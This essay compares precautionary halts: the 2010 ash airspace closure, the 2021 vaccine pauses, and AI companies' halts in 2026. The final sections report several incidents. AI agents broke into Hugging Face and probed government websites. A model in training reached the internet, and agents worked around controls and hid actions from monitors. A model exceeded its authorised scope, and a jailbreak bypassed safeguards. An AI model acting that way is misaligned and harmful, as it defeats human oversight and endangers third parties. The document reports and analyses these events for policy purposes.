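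That is roughly $17,000 in lost revenue for each cancelled flight. If a crash would do $1 billion of harm, an illustrative figure, the cost-loss rule says to cancel any flight if ash raises its chance of crashing by more than about 1 in 59,000. Grounding 100,000 flights would then have been worthwhile if it prevented two crashes. The airlines' losses therefore did not prove that the closure was excessive. But nobody in April 2010 could say whether the risk was above that level, because engine makers had never stated how much ash their engines could tolerate.

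### Five days to a new limit

The CAA started looking for a tolerable level of ash on the second day of the closure, in conference calls with almost 100 organisations. On 18 April the engine makers asked for more data before they would agree to a limit. European transport ministers agreed on a system of three zones the next day, although the manufacturers still disagreed about the limit. By the evening of 20 April the CAA's board had adopted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. British airspace reopened at 10 p.m., and nine engine makers publicly supported the new limit.

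The limit continued to rise after the emergency had passed:

| Date | Ash in which airliners could fly in UK airspace (per cubic metre) | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2010 | None, or in practice about 0.2 mg | Avoid all forecast ash |
| 20 April 2010 | Up to 2 mg | Extra inspections of engines and airframes |
| 17 May 2010 | Up to 4 mg | Above 2 mg, limited flying time and a safety case |
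| Current rules | No fixed ceiling on forecast ash | Above 2 mg, a safety case accepted by the regulator |

The 0.2 mg in the first row follows from Villiers' statement that the limit had risen by a factor of 20. A safety case is an airline's written argument that it understands a hazard and can operate safely despite it, supported by evidence from its aircraft and engine makers.

Part of this change was a sensible response to new information. Before the closure, manufacturers had advised against flying wherever there was a risk of ash. During the closure, test flights measured the cloud, and manufacturers said for the first time how much ash their engines could withstand.

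But the CAA was also under heavy pressure to raise the limit. Airlines attacked the ash forecasts, and Villiers said that the CAA and the airlines had been pressing manufacturers to state clearly what was safe. She told Parliament in June that the government was "not letting up the pressure" and that officials were working towards a further increase in the limit. A neutral review would have looked for the right limit, which could have been lower.

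The engine maker Rolls-Royce later admitted, in its position statement *Volcanic Ash and Aviation* (Clarkson, 2017), that the urgency of 2010 led people to adopt the concepts behind the new rules before they understood them in depth. For example, they assumed that ash becomes visible at about 2 mg per cubic metre. The following year, a scientific group advising ICAO concluded that ash can start to become visible anywhere between about 0.01 and 10 mg per cubic metre, so a pilot who sees no ash may still be flying through a good deal of it.

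The limit was also based only on the concentration of ash, whereas an engine's risk depends on the dose, which is the concentration multiplied by the time spent in it. After several years of tests and modelling, Rolls-Royce concluded that its large Trent and RB211 engines could spend two hours in 2 mg of ash per cubic metre of air, or one hour in 4 mg, without a significant loss of safety. The numbers regulators chose in 2010 turned out to be reasonable for short flights through ash, but regulators did not have this evidence at the time.

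AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a capability threshold. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task one time in 20 may look acceptable in a single test, but not if thousands of copies attempt the task every day. Developers would want the threshold to reflect how widely people will use the model, and would do better to work this out before a halt than during one.

### How dangerous the ash was

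*Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles* (Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues, 2011) compares ash that fell about 55 kilometres east of the crater on 15 April with ash from a calmer phase on 27 April, to assess whether the fears had been justified. The early ash contained far more very fine particles, which can travel a long way. The particles were hard enough to scratch an aircraft's windows, and they stayed sharp after two weeks of stirring in water. The glass in them melted completely at 1,147°C, well below the 1,500 to 2,000°C that a jet engine reaches. Gislason and colleagues concluded that concerns for air transport were "well grounded".

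Ryanair, a large Irish budget airline, called the study "nonsensical". According to Centre for Aviation's *Ryanair rejects “nonsensical” report justifying volcanic ash airspace closures over Europe* (2011), the airline said it had never objected to closing the airspace within about 50 miles of the volcano. It complained that there had been no evidence of ash over large parts of Britain and continental Europe.

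Ryanair had found a gap in the argument. Gislason and colleagues used samples from the ground in Iceland to test what the particles could do to an aircraft. They did not measure how much ash there was over London or Frankfurt, and dangerous ash can be harmless at low concentrations. But Ryanair was wrong to suggest there had been no ash. During the closure, ground-based instruments detected it over Britain, and an aircraft operator in Cornwall found it on an airframe after landing.

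Measurements from the air suggest that most of the ash was thin. *Airborne observations of the Eyjafjalla volcano ash cloud over Europe* (Schumann, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2011) reports that a research jet entered ash plumes 34 times between 19 April and 18 May. The measured concentrations were always below 1 mg per cubic metre, although they could be wrong by a factor of two. The jet spent about an hour in ash averaging roughly 0.2 mg per cubic metre without engine damage.

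The undamaged engine is weak evidence by itself, because in that hour it took in only a twentieth of the dose that Rolls-Royce later accepted for its own engines. The concentrations are more informative. At 1 mg per cubic metre, a Rolls-Royce engine would take four hours to reach that dose. The plumes were typically 100 to 300 kilometres wide, and an airliner would cross one in 20 minutes or less. A single crossing would probably have been safe, although an aircraft that crossed several plumes a day would accumulate ash.

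However, the research flights began only on the fifth day of the closure. Gislason and colleagues report that the volcano produced most ash in the first three days of the explosive phase, and output then fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The flights therefore missed the period when the closure was most likely to have been necessary.

In *Determination of time- and height-resolved volcanic ash emissions*, Stohl, Prata and colleagues (2011) estimated ash concentrations with a model that combined satellite data with simulated winds. They estimated that ash exceeded 2 mg per cubic metre, at some altitude, over at most about 1.5% of the European area (range 0.2% to 2.8%). It exceeded the much stricter limit for flying without restrictions over at most 14% of the area, and rarely exceeded 4 mg per cubic metre anywhere.

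By the standard regulators adopted on 20 April, most of the closure was a false alarm. It was a hit in a small part of the airspace, but officials could not tell at the time which part. Stohl and colleagues had months to combine observations that forecasters did not have in April 2010, and the areas with little ash may still have included busy routes. As with the evacuation of Guadeloupe, the outcome does not show that the first decision was bad. Keeping the airspace closed is harder to defend for each further day without measurements from the air.

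### Grímsvötn and the "mythical" red zone

The new rules faced a serious test on 21 May 2011, when Grímsvötn, another Icelandic volcano, erupted. Its ash disrupted flights over Iceland, Scotland and northern Germany. Airlines needed an approved safety case to fly where the Met Office, Britain's weather service, forecast thick ash. Regulators did not close the airspace of whole countries, as they had done in 2010.

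According to the CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace*, airlines cancelled 900 of the 90,000 flights planned in Europe from 23 to 25 May, or 1%. At the worst point in 2010, traffic fell by 79%. The rules were not the only reason for the difference, because the disruption lasted only a few days and the ash affected a smaller area. But under a rule against flying in any ash, airlines would certainly have had to cancel more flights.

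Channel 4's *Icelandic roulette as airlines defy volcanic ash* reported that British Airways and Ryanair still accused the CAA of excessive caution. On 24 May Ryanair flew an aircraft without passengers from Glasgow Prestwick over Inverness, Aberdeen and Edinburgh, and said it found no ash in the "red zone" of high concentration. Chief executive Michael O'Leary said "There's no cloud over Scotland," according to The Irish Times' *Ryanair says test flight found no ash*. International Business Times' *Defiant airline flies through Grimsvotn ash cloud* reported that the airline called the red zone "mythical" and a "misguided invention" of the Met Office and the CAA.

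The test was worth very little, even with an engine inspection afterwards. Radar tracking showed that the aircraft had never flown directly through the area of high contamination, according to the authorities cited in City A.M.'s *Airlines hit as ash cloud reaches UK*. The CAA also said the aircraft lacked the equipment to tell whether high levels of ash were present, according to FlightGlobal's *UK CAA casts doubt on Ryanair ash-spotting mission*.

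Anyone harmed by a halt has an interest in showing that it was unnecessary, and a badly designed test can quickly seem to do so. An AI company that disputed a regulator's halt could likewise run its model for an afternoon, see nothing alarming and announce that there had been no danger. The regulator can answer such a claim more easily if it has said beforehand what counts as a valid test.

Ryanair no longer believed the warnings, but it still complied with them because a regulator could compel it to. On the orders of Ireland's aviation regulator, it cancelled its flights to and from Scottish airports, 36 of them on the day of its test flight. The Engineer's *IMechE director calls for more testing of ash cloud dispersal* reported that Ryanair then grounded flights in northern Germany as well.

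This result differs from those of the tornado and hurricane studies, where nobody forces people to take shelter. It suggests that loss of trust matters less, at least at first, when a halt has the force of law. Distrust can still change the law. The airlines could not ignore a closure in 2011, but their complaints in 2010 had helped change the conditions under which a regulator could order one.

After 2010, ICAO established the principle that airlines are responsible for deciding when and where to fly in airspace that may contain ash, if their national regulator has approved their risk assessment. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, consulted the industry in 2012 and heard that there was no reason to depart from this "operator-centric approach". Under the CAA's current rules, an airline with an accepted safety case may fly even where the forecast shows 4 mg or more, if it is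 satisfied that no dense ash is present at the time.

Regulators can still refuse to accept an airline's safety case, and Ryanair's cancellations show that they could use this veto. But they gave up blanket closures as a normal response to ash. This may not have made flying less safe, because the old rule also closed a lot of harmless air. However, the system now depends more on each airline's judgement and on forecasts good enough to show where the thick ash is.

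The closures of May 2010 are further evidence that the power to halt flights survived. Britain closed airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland when ash returned from 3 to 5 May and exceeded the new limit, which the engine makers had endorsed. It had reopened its airspace under great pressure less than two weeks earlier.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. They knew of six women who had developed a rare blood clot in the brain together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then, so there was fewer than one known case per million doses.

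Such a low threshold was easier to defend because most Americans could get one of two other vaccines instead. The pause was also meant to give doctors time to learn how to recognise and treat this condition, because heparin, which they often use to treat clots, can be dangerous for patients who have it.

The agencies left the decision on whether to bring the vaccine back to a review by the CDC's outside advisers, and did not name a number of cases that would decide it. The advisers concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk for adults. The pause ended on 23 April, after ten days, and the vaccine returned with a warning about clots. By then the agencies had confirmed 15 cases among about eight million doses, all in women and most in women under 50.

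Known cases more than doubled during the pause, while the number of doses rose by less than a fifth. Some people had fallen ill earlier without anyone connecting their illness to the vaccine, and others developed symptoms after the pause began. An authority can therefore use the time during a halt to gather evidence about whether the halt was needed. Unlike an unverifiable halt, this one left millions of vaccinated people whose health doctors could follow.

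The danger was real, and the authorities later acted on it more firmly. In December 2021 the CDC recommended the two other vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. In May 2022 the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's to adults who could not have another vaccine or would otherwise refuse vaccination. The pause had not prevented the agencies from limiting the vaccine's use later.

It is less clear whether the pause changed their threshold. In June 2021, after reports of heart inflammation following the other two vaccines, the FDA added a warning but did not order a pause. Most of those patients recovered quickly, and the two vaccines made up most of the American supply, so a pause would have done much more harm than the one in April. The FDA may have become reluctant to halt again, but the cost-loss rule could have produced both decisions even if its attitude had not changed.

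The pause's effect on the public is hard to isolate because the whole country paused at once. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked in mid-April 2021 and then fell, but many of the people most eager to be vaccinated had already received a vaccine, so the decline might have happened anyway.

Researchers can address this by asking people how they would have felt without the pause. In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) put such questions to unvaccinated adults in a web survey. They also found gaps in the public's understanding of what the CDC had said about the pause. Answers to hypothetical questions deserve the same caution here as in the tornado research.

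### European countries that paused AstraZeneca and those that did not

Europe is a better comparison because its governments disagreed. By 10 March 2021, the European Medicines Agency had received 30 reports of blood clots among about five million people who had taken the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. The agency said this was no more than one would expect in the general population, and the World Health Organization recommended continuing to use the vaccine. Many countries paused it anyway, usually for about a week.

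The comparison with the general population was a poor guide to this danger because it counted all clots together. The syndrome that worried doctors combined clots with a low platelet count, and ordinary clots are common enough to hide a small number of such cases. AI developers could hide a rare but serious kind of failure in the same way by reporting only a model's overall rate of misbehaviour.

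Critics warned that the pauses would destroy confidence in vaccination. A YouGov poll of about 8,000 people in seven countries, taken between 12 and 18 March, partly supported them. In France, Germany, Spain and Italy, more people thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier surveys. The poll could not separate the effect of the pauses from the effect of the clot reports, which people would have heard about anyway.

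Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared uptake in 19 countries that paused the vaccine with uptake in nine that did not. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how uptake changed over time in each group and treats any extra change in the countries that paused as the effect of the pause. Uptake in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, as the method requires, and the researchers adjusted for vaccine supply.

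They found no statistically significant effect on uptake of the AstraZeneca vaccine or of Covid-19 vaccines in general. The intervals below are approximate and follow from the significance levels that they reported:

| Share of people who had received | Estimated effect of the pause (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A first dose of any vaccine (adults) | −0.52 | −6 to 5 |
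| Both doses of any vaccine (adults) | −1.49 | −5 to 2 |
| A first dose of AstraZeneca (whole population) | +0.56 | −1 to 2 |
| Both doses of AstraZeneca (whole population) | −0.07 | −0.3 to 0.1 |

The study is good evidence that the pause did not cause a collapse in vaccination. It is weaker evidence that the pause did no harm, since the data would also fit a loss of five percentage points in first doses, or 2.5 million people in a country with 50 million adults.

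Scarcity could also have hidden a loss of confidence. In early 2021 many Europeans were still waiting for a vaccine. If one person refused a dose, the clinic could often give it to somebody else, and uptake would look the same. Adjusting for supply does not fix this, because clinics could keep using every available dose even as the queue became shorter. Reluctance would show up only once supply exceeded demand, and the data end in early May.

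People in the nine comparison countries also heard about the pauses elsewhere. If the news frightened them as well, the difference between the groups would understate the harm. Jain and Lorgelly accept that this could have happened, and they assume that a national decision affects confidence more than general media coverage does. They left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine, so their result applies only to short pauses after which use resumed.

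Jain and Lorgelly think it probably helped that the pause was short and the public messages were reassuring. Officials described the clots as serious but very rare, and presented the pause as a normal precaution. This account is plausible and agrees with Mackie's advice to explain false alarms to the public, but the study did not compare countries that explained the pause well with countries that explained it badly.

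European governments were still willing to act after the pauses. From the second week of April, within a month of stopping the AstraZeneca vaccine for everyone, 12 of the 28 countries restricted it to older people because the balance of risk and benefit looked worse for the young. When Jain and Lorgelly excluded these countries, they still found no significant effect, but only 16 countries remained, so a modest effect would have been even harder to detect.

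People who distrusted AstraZeneca's vaccine could wait for a different one, so they could lose confidence in that product and still support vaccination. A halt to one AI model might work similarly if customers can switch to an older version or to a competitor. The developer would then bear most of the damage and would have a strong motive to avoid another halt, even if the public had reacted calmly to the first. During the airspace closure, passengers couldn't switch to another airline because every airline was grounded, and the whole industry pushed for a different rule.

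## AI warnings and halts from 2019 to 2026

AI companies began stopping their own work in 2026 and, like the aviation and vaccine regulators, soon had to decide whether to stop again. By then, critics had for years accused people who warn about AI of crying wolf. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, said at a conference in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the warnings because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". These critics often cite OpenAI's handling of a language model in 2019 and an open letter from 2023.

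### GPT-2 and the 2023 pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing English. The company published only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news articles, spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

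OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned people misusing it for things like fake news and spam, not AI ending the world. It looks like a false alarm, since the full model caused no obvious wave of harm once it was released. A staged release is one of the few kinds of halt that people can check afterwards, because the model eventually comes out. The nine-month delay may have helped a little, since researchers used it to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. But two recent graduates published their own copy of similar size in August, so the delay would not have held up a determined spammer for long.

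The episode did little to make OpenAI less cautious. In 2020 the company offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an online service it controlled, though it also had commercial reasons for doing so.

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. The signatories, who included prominent AI researchers and Elon Musk, called on all developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. No major developer paused, and companies have since trained far more powerful systems without a catastrophe.

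The signatories gave no date for a disaster and did not claim that the next model would cause one. Nobody took the precaution they asked for, so there was no needless halt for people to resent. A better criticism is that they set the threshold too low. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

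Amodei is not a neutral judge, since the letter was addressed to companies like his, but his objection about timing is reasonable. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two now.

In 2023, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed that developers be ready to pause or withdraw models that nobody could show to be "absolutely trustworthy". The proposal covered models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations, a figure Meta had probably passed with Llama 2, which it had released for anyone to download that summer. A developer that followed the proposal strictly might have halted a model that turned out to be fairly harmless.

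Critics sometimes count forecasts as false alarms before they have come due. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. It is also unfair to treat every call for regulation as a prediction of disaster, because someone can favour a precaution against a disaster they think unlikely. But when a forecast has a distant deadline, or none, the people giving the warning cannot prove sceptics wrong either unless the catastrophe happens.

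Another common comparison is with Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many of them stored years as two digits. Programmers spent more than a decade repairing the fault, and when the day passed quietly, many people concluded that the panic had been foolish. The comparison shows how easily people can mistake successful prevention for a false alarm. It is a poor guide to AI in another respect, because programmers knew how to fix Y2K, while researchers do not agree on how to keep very capable AI under control.

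### The halts of 2026

The main halts and delays of 2026 were these:

| Start | What set it off | Who decided | What stopped | Length | Was the danger confirmed? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Report of a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards | US Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for everyone else | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | Disputed: the bypass worked, but Anthropic says it exposed nothing dangerous | Users lost both models; more harmless requests blocked afterwards |
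| July | Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Varied by project | Yes | Delays to research |
| 7 August | Signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Varied by project | Yes, by 1 September | Delays to research |
| Announced 18 August | The break-in and the signs from Astra | OpenAI | Part of the training of models intended for release | Two weeks | Yes | Delays to research |
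| 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Yes | Lost ground to competitors, according to OpenAI's leaders |
| Reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI | A release planned for October | Open-ended | Only in internal tests | No figure given |
| Announced 30 November | No incident | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | No specific danger alleged | Lost time against competitors |

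There were also smaller stops. For example, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents in which it worked around the company's controls.

The number of halts depends on how one groups them. The Associated Press counted OpenAI's September halt as the company's second in three months, treating everything from July and August as one halt. Anyone studying whether each halt weakened the next would first have to decide how to group them.

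### Who stopped Claude Fable 5, and why

The only halt in the table that a government ordered is also the closest to a false alarm. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, sent Anthropic an export-control directive, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of US export controls for such a purpose. The directive barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using the models, and Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using both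 models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked all users.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

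Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If those results are right, the Amazon researchers had found a real hole in the safeguards, but the finding was what hospitals call a non-actionable alarm, because the hole gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

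These results come from the company whose product was suspended, and the public has heard much less from the government. Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Officials may have reasoned that if researchers could find a small hole in the safeguards within three days, somebody might soon find a larger one. That would be serious because only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of exposing those abilities to criminals could justify a suspension of a few weeks.

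This reasoning is a problem because it applies to every model. Anthropic says that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it objected in June that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A trigger that fires on any jailbreak is like the old aviation rule against any volcanic ash. Its false alarm rate would be nearly 100%, because researchers can find a minor bypass in almost any safe model.

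Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. It is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. Had the scheme been in place then, officials could have disputed the score, but both sides would have been arguing about the same question. The scheme's obvious weakness is that the companies drafting it sell AI models and benefit from low scores.

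The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after ordering them. That is slightly longer than the two weeks given in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Users got Fable 5 back the day after the controls were lifted. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks suspicious requests, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. It stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

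Anthropic had already set the filters on Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. The halt therefore ended with even more false alarms, though each now affects only a single request. The extra blocking may be better than a halt, since a blocked request goes to an older model and a halt stops everything. But if the blocked technique was as harmless as Anthropic says, blocking it may not have made anyone safer.

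Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department might have avoided the halt by first asking its own specialists to examine the report, though that would have taken time.

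Anthropic remained cooperative after the order. Like Ryanair in 2011, it complied but publicly disagreed. It later offered the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for research. It was legally required to comply, and it needed the government's agreement to get its product back.

The order came during a long dispute over the military use of Anthropic's models, which eWeek says had involved threats, court battles and public attacks. That history makes it easy to suspect officials of a political motive, though it does not show that they had one. People who suspect such a motive may distrust the next order even if the evidence behind it is good.

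### OpenAI's halts from July to October

OpenAI stopped work several times in the three months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining projects one by one to decide which could safely resume. In August it added restrictions on Astra.

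OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, often using tools, and is rewarded for good results, so a capable model could do damage. OpenAI spent the time attacking and strengthening its own research environments and extending its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it looked for signs of bad behaviour in smaller runs. According to its *Path to Astra*, it started the large run on 28 August.

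OpenAI was worried about competitors even as it slowed down. Axios quotes its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, describing an "incredible feeling of urgency" and a need to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere.

Press reports disagree about what led to the September halt. Condon's Associated Press article, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), says OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer involving government websites. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) instead links the halt to the agent that got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's own report dates that incident to 20 September.

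OpenAI's later account supports the earlier date. ANI, another Indian news agency, quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. The Associated Press probably mistook the date of the announcement for the date of the decision.

Whether the halt was justified depends partly on its cause. In the incidents on government websites, some agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. Someone could reasonably think that stopping all training was too strong a response to those incidents. That is harder to argue if the halt was a response to a model getting out of a closed training run, even though monitoring caught it within minutes.

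OpenAI used the 11 days to look for other escape routes by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. The agents could use these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with each other across barriers meant to keep them apart.

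One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web systems use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that attackers could have exploited the flaw to run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but have only now released a new version.

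These discoveries are unusually good evidence that a halt was worthwhile. If OpenAI had corrected the one faulty setting and carried on, the other routes would have stayed open. Like the vaccine pause of 2021, the halt gave investigators time to learn whether it had been needed. However, the agents had instructions to break out, so the exercise shows what a model could do but provides little evidence of how often one would try.

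OpenAI also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found, in a pilot review earlier that year, a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

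OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is much harder to assess. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a sensible reason to hold back a model that works with little supervision. But outsiders cannot tell how serious the failures were, and if the model is never released, nobody can observe how it would have behaved in customers' hands.

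### Anthropic's delay without an incident

In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 30 November, with no such rule in place, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay runs from November to January, and that Amodei will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then.

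Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant as a small first limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

Amodei does not regard any of this as a pause in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not treat the six-week delay as a response to evidence of that kind, so it can be judged only on whether the time was well used, not as a false alarm in the ordinary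 sense.

A six-week delay is a substantial concession by Amodei's figures. He says the American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If competitors kept working at full speed and Anthropic gained nothing from the delay, it would lose 12% to 23% of such a lead over China. METR has estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks in late 2026 may have been worth as much progress as 12 weeks in late 2025.

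The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on what competitors gained from OpenAI's two dated halts, which lasted about 25 days in total. The actual gain was probably smaller, because the August halt covered only some training and OpenAI's staff spent both halts on security work they would have had to do eventually. To measure the gain properly, a researcher would need to compare how far competitors had closed the gap before and after each halt, which would be very difficult because companies release models at irregular intervals for many other reasons.

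Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after the company joined the stock market. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news. If they did welcome the delay, that would weaken the argument that a company always suffers for halting, and would support the claim that safety warnings are good for business.

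### Accusations of self-interest, and replies

That suspicion was already common in September. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Amodei and Sam Altman had then called for slower development. The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 US housing crash, called the proposed slowdown "self-serving". Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* sets out his argument that a general slowdown would protect the large American companies from the Chinese and open-source developers who are catching up with them. He also argues that when a company says its product is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it is advertising the product's power.

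Steve Eisman, who made his name betting against the housing market, said that AI companies have nothing to keep competitors out and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", according to Asianet Newsable.

Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, questioned the danger as well as the motive. He called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science". He accepted that AI brings real risks such as cyberattacks, and wants companies to handle them as practical engineering problems. Donald Trump called concerns about AI "a hoax". When reporters asked about a slowdown after OpenAI's September halt, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China.

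An essay in the British magazine Prospect made a different complaint, arguing that the AI industry has spent years cultivating a myth of its own genius and that warnings of extinction are part of that myth. Its author takes AI's present harms seriously, including disinformation and the power of a few companies. The essay quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that regulation built around "a future fantasy" would neglect those harms. Such critics want more control over AI companies, so they might well support a halt after a break-in but reject one based on a forecast.

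Some opponents of a general slowdown also accept halts in particular cases. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that companies can move quickly and pause when a system is not safe. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks competition and legal liability already give developers enough reason to be careful. Both rejected a coordinated slowdown across the industry, which is a much larger step than anything in the table.

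The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply to the charge of self-interest in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that experts with no stake in the large companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

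Alexander also shows that some executives held these views long before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried about companies racing each other and hoped to get them to cooperate. Alexander says Amodei constantly insisted in those years that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

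This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says, but it does not show that he is right about the danger. A person who has always thought AI too dangerous to release could be expected to raise some false alarms. Tom's Guide also observes that a company can believe its warnings and still profit from them. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission official, is concerned that large companies could keep out cheaper competitors by agreeing to slow down, even if every executive is sincere.

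The charge of self-interest is also weaker against the halts than against the general warnings. OpenAI stopped work in July because its agents had broken into another company, which noticed the attack before OpenAI did, so a marketing motive seems unlikely. Outsiders have much less evidence to judge by when a company withholds a model because of its own unpublished tests or delays training to meet its own standard.

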